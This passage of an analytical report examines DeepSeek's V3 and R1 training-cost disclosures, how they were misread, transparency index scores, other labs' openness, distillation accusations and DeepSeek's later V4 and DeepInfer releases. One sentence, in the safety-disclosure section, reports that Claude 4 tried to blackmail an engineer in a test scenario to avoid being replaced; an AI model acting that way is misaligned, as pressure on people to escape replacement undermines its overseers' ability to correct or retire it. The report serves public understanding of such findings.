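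Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls. The fourfold trend was his guess, the factor of two was his judgement, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B uses public numbers and favours DeepSeek much more. V3 came out five months after Llama, took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours, and did better on most of DeepSeek's tests. A fourfold annual trend would have cut the cost by less than half in those five months. V3 was therefore a large advance on the best open American model, but perhaps no advance on what the closed labs could do in private. Epoch AI similarly guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US labs in software efficiency.

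### R1's $294,000

Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the January 2025 report to hide how many GPUs it had. They expected that generating R1's training data and then running the reinforcement learning had taken a lot of compute. Amodei, however, thought making R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, and Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million.

When DeepSeek published its own figures that September, they were lower still. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours (512 H800s for 198 hours), creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of training V3, the base model, which would bring it to about $5.9 million. It also excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia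 chip. DeepSeek mentions these experiments in the accompanying text but doesn't give their GPU-hours.

The published settings allow a rough check of the 198 hours for R1-Zero. The model wrote its answers in rounds, with 16 updates after each, so 10,400 updates make 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer at the limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one at the later limit of 65,536 takes 22, so the 198 hours are believable. Epoch AI's estimate was too high mainly because it assumed 65,536 answers per update, a number from an earlier DeepSeek paper, when the real number was 512. The cost did not fall in proportion, probably because many chips sat idle in each round until the longest answers were finished.

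The $10,000 that DeepSeek's table lists for data generation is also about right. The roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek kept contain 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost a customer about $4,700 at V3's original price of $1.10 per million output tokens. The rest leaves room for rejected answers.

This removes most of the suspicion. Training R1 used a quarter as many GPUs as DeepSeek had already disclosed for V3, and the whole job would have taken three days on V3's cluster. The table doesn't cover the experiments behind R1, which may have used far more compute. DeepSeek may have omitted the figure in January for some other reason, or just because it didn't think the figure was important.

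### How the press and investors read the figures

The first people to comment on V3 compared equivalent figures. In December 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is a fair description of what the final run costs a team that already knows exactly what to do.

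The confusion spread a month later, when R1 made DeepSeek famous. R1's report gave no cost, so journalists used V3's in their headlines. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Investors feared that lower-cost models would threaten the dominance of companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Anyone who sold Nvidia because of the $6 million figure had to believe that it was the full cost of developing such a model and that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. The first belief was wrong, and the second was doubtful whatever the true cost, because labs can spend what they save on training better models. Amodei made this argument and called the fall baffling. Patel and colleagues reported that same week that H100 prices were soaring. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the cost figure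 and how much to surprise that a Chinese company had matched o1.

Some reports exaggerated how little DeepSeek had spent, and others how much. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those models at $280 million each. The ratio to Llama 3.1 405B was about one to eleven. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market, training costs range in the billions* presented SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole company as the cost of training R1. In September, ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's 2024 projection that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* did note that the figure left out the much larger cost of V3.

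DeepSeek deserves some of the blame, though less than those who repeated the number without its caveat, which is clear and comes straight after the figure. Lambert, who had called it deceptive to price a model by its final run, added a note to his article acknowledging that DeepSeek had made the same point. But DeepSeek also converted the hours into dollars and wrote that its "total training costs amount to only $5.576M". The abstract says, without a caveat, that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The R1 table is harder to excuse. By September 2025 DeepSeek knew how people had read the first figure, yet it published $294,000 as the total training cost of R1, with no reminder beside the table that the base model had cost about 19 times as much.

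The misreading persists in some places in 2026. In March, Denain and Wu wrote that people discussing the cost of a frontier model often still mean only the final training run. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, lists $5.576 million as V3's cost in a table of training effort. A government that budgeted on that basis would have nothing for experiments or staff. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes an example of the opposite error, in which an automated fact-checker wrongly dismissed the $5.6 million as a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek had never reported. The human reviewers accepted its verdict because the statement being checked also contained a unit error, and they did not correct the mistake about the source.

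## How complete the disclosure was and whether other labs followed

Outsiders might want to know much more about a model than an accurate count of its GPU-hours. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored the flagship models of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Anthropic received 46 points, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Meta 31. DeepSeek finished three points behind OpenAI even though it had published far more about its engineering.

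### What the indexes counted

The Stanford index has 34 indicators on how a company built its model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on what happens after release, such as usage policies and monitoring. DeepSeek earned 11, 14 and 7 points in these groups. OpenAI earned at most 3 in the first, 13 in the second and at least 19 in the third. A selection of the categories shows where the companies differ:

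| Category (points available) | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Data properties (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compute (9) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Risks (5) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
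| Safeguards for deployers (5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total (100) | 32 | 35 | 46 | 41 | 31 |

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek credit for disclosing the amount of training data, the number and type of chips, the training time, the architecture and the weights. It gives none for data sources, training code, total FLOP, research compute or full cost. Some of this scoring is strict. The scorers acknowledged that readers could estimate V3's FLOP from its GPU-hours, but they wanted the company to state the number. They also gave no credit for the $5.576 million cost figure, because it covers only compute.

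Every indicator counts equally, so DeepSeek earned one point for releasing a configuration file from which an engineer can rebuild R1's architecture, the same as a company earns for publishing a change log. Equal weighting is reasonable for an index meant to serve regulators and customers as well as researchers, but it makes the total a poor guide to how much a rival lab could learn. The three-point gap also means little. The two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about 11 indicators, and DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, had not submitted a report on its own practices, so the researchers had to search for the information. But they also counted details that DeepSeek disclosed only in *Nature*, so R1 would probably have scored lower in January 2025.

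The scores of zero for data sources are harder to dispute, and most of the industry received them too. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Listing sources makes such a suit easier to bring.

DeepSeek disclosed less about safety than the US labs. When it released R1, it listed the risks it had considered but published no risk tests, and its safety results appeared in *Nature* eight months later. OpenAI's system card for o1 (December 2024) reported attempts to break the model's safeguards, findings from outside testers, and a "medium" rating for the model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (May 2025) reported that in a test scenario the model had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy learns more from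 these cards than from DeepSeek's two reports. Readers still have to trust the companies, because IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to publish a risk test that outsiders could repeat.

The European Open Source AI Index rates models on the narrower question of whether other people could inspect and rebuild them. Blankvoort and Dingemanse judged DeepSeek's models to be "at best" open weights, a little more open than Meta's Llama and well short of Ai2's OLMo. They noted that DeepSeek's model card had no risk assessment and no discussion of limitations or biases. They also doubted that the licence counted as open source, but R1's weights carry the standard MIT licence, which clearly does.

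The two indexes can give very different results. IBM scored 95 in Stanford's index, the highest score in that index's history, but its Granite models ranked a few places below R1 in the European index's August 2026 list. However, DeepSeek did badly on training data and code in both.

### Weights and methods at other labs

On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority.

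OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. According to the model card, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and training took 2.1 million H100 hours. The card also describes the model's layers, experts and attention in enough detail to rebuild them. This was much more detail than OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4. But the card describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and it says little about the reinforcement learning except that the methods resembled those used for o3.

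Without a token count, nobody can check OpenAI's GPU-hours as Epoch AI did for V3. If OpenAI's chips had worked as fast as DeepSeek's, 2.1 million hours would have covered about 84 trillion tokens, which seems too many. The chips probably did less work per hour, or the total includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5. Its system card gave no parameter count, token count or training compute, and described the training data in the same broad categories as the o1 card. OpenAI was now willing to release weights, at least for weaker models, but still disclosed little about how it built its best one.

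DeepSeek probably helped to bring about gpt-oss, since Altman's remark came eleven days after R1 and answered a question about openness. Alibaba and Meta were also putting pressure on OpenAI by winning developers with open weights, and when Altman announced gpt-oss, he said he wanted the world to build on an American open system based on democratic values. There is better evidence that DeepSeek influenced a smaller change, because Altman credited R1 when he promised in the same Reddit session to show users more of the reasoning behind OpenAI's answers. OpenAI did so a week later, though it still showed a summary instead of the raw text.

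Elsewhere, disclosure seems to have declined. The Stanford index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the rest stricter. They also added four companies, including DeepSeek, that all scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average is 49, so their addition accounts for about half of the fall.

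Some changes in disclosure do not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. Meta had published about as much on Llama 3.1 as DeepSeek had on its models, but issued no technical report for Llama 4. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

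The index is an early test, because the researchers chose the models in May 2025, four months after R1. But a lab can quickly publish a parameter count. If DeepSeek's example had shamed the leading US labs into disclosing such facts about their best models, those disclosures should have appeared by then.

Legislation may have more effect. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and both the EU and California require some disclosure about risks. These rules mostly cover what DeepSeek left out, and they do not require anyone to publish an architecture or a training recipe.

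### Who used the methods

Other developers used DeepSeek's methods much more than they followed its example of openness. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open-R1 project within days of R1's release to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By May 2025 it had published 350,000 examples of R1's reasoning and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model about as good as DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. Distillation was the easiest part of the R1 report to reproduce, and the large-scale reinforcement learning was much harder.

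A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had difficulty reproducing DeepSeek's results. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues applied GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 30% on the AIME mathematics problems, where DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. They attributed the gap to details missing from the R1 report. After several changes they reached 50%. Two of the changes were raising the upper limit on each update, a setting that DeepSeek did not disclose until September, and dropping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The team was well equipped and learned what to try from the January report, but it still needed about two months to work out the rest.

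V3's architecture was easier to reuse because DeepSeek had published all of it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, wrote in its *Kimi K2* report (2025) that its trillion-parameter model followed a similar design. Moonshot also explained the main changes, such as using 384 experts instead of 256 and halving the number of attention heads. In 2026, the US start-up Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, reused V3's design for its Inkling model.

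The gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts like V3, but that isn't evidence of copying. Google's Gemini 1.5 was also a mixture of experts, almost a year before V3, and gpt-oss does not use DeepSeek's method of compressing attention memory. Moonshot said it had followed DeepSeek's design, but the closed labs publish too little for anyone to tell whether they followed it too.

### Distillation and the pull towards secrecy

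Within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, which Stanford CRFM quotes. It said that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly. It denied deliberately including such answers in the last phase of pre-training.

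DeepSeek's account is plausible, since people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for about two years. It also fits the R1 report in one respect. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, and R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate. But outsiders cannot settle the question, because DeepSeek has not released the data that would support its account and OpenAI has not released the evidence for its accusation.

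Anthropic later made more specific accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, but said DeepSeek had used some of them to ask Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which would be useful for training a reasoning model.

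In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees took up the charge in a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee. They said that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. The committees relied partly on classified briefings, so the public cannot check all the evidence for this finding. Even if the finding is right about recent models, it does not show how DeepSeek trained V3 or R1. Distillation would not explain the savings from V3's architecture either, since other labs have reused that design and found that it works.

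R1 pushed OpenAI to show a little more of its models' reasoning, but the success of R1's distilled models also gave every lab a reason to hide reasoning that competitors could use for distillation. In the Reddit session of January 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, cited this risk to explain why the company might not show all of its models' reasoning. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning in February 2025 but summarized Claude 4's longer traces in May, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5's raw reasoning with summaries that same month.

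The chairmen leading the House investigation want to punish illicit extraction, which favours tighter control of outputs, but they also want a competitive American open-weight model. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether US companies had to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones. A lab could satisfy both of the chairmen's demands by releasing weights without disclosing its methods, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

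### DeepSeek's own later disclosures

DeepSeek has kept publishing its methods but has become less forthcoming about compute. It released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The accompanying report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. It describes the layers, experts, batch size and learning rate in as much detail as the V3 report did. The V3 report gave the GPU-hours in its abstract, but the V4 report's abstract, introduction and pre-training section don't give the GPU-hours, number of chips or cost.

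Readers can still estimate the compute. The usual rule multiplies 6 by 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's total. At V3's speed and DeepSeek's old price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would take 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million. But the hours and cost rest on a guess about efficiency, which readers could measure from the V3 report. DeepSeek has not said why it omitted the figure. It may have done so because people misread the last one, or because its chips draw attention from US officials.

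The V4 report openly describes problems in training. V3 had trained smoothly, but V4's error repeatedly jumped, and returning to an earlier state did not prevent further jumps. DeepSeek describes two fixes and admits that it does not fully understand why they work. In one, the router chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, which slows training by about 20% while it is switched on. The other caps extreme values inside the network, a technique DeepSeek credits to OpenAI, which had used it in gpt-oss. V4 also uses a training algorithm called Muon, which Moonshot had shown to work on large models. DeepSeek was therefore benefiting from other labs' publications, including those of a lab it had helped push toward publishing.

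Other gaps remain in the V4 report. It describes the model's data by type, with more long documents such as scientific papers, but doesn't name the sources. Its table of contents lists evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but no section on safety.

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. It divides requests among many chips and works on both Nvidia's and Huawei's. In Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), the company said one cluster running DeepInfer served 155 trillion tokens a day, and it promised to add the code for future models. A companion tool, deepseek-recipe, makes other hosts' versions of a model behave like DeepSeek's own service.

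This release probably hurt DeepSeek's business more than its earlier ones did. Its hosting business depended on running the models more cheaply than anyone else could. In February 2025 it had published parts of its serving code and figures for one day on which renting the GPUs would have cost $87,072 and the tokens served would have brought in $562,027 at full price. The 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, reported in October 2026 that keeping the full software private had helped to protect this income, and that large cloud companies might now be able to serve the models for less than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek also stands to gain because the software makes its models easier to adopt and Huawei's chips more useful. Still, the release is hard to reconcile with the view that DeepSeek is open only where openness carries little competitive risk.

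DeepInfer runs finished models, so it does not supply the training code and data that both indexes found missing. Beijing may also influence how open DeepSeek is in the future. The House report mentions accounts that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.
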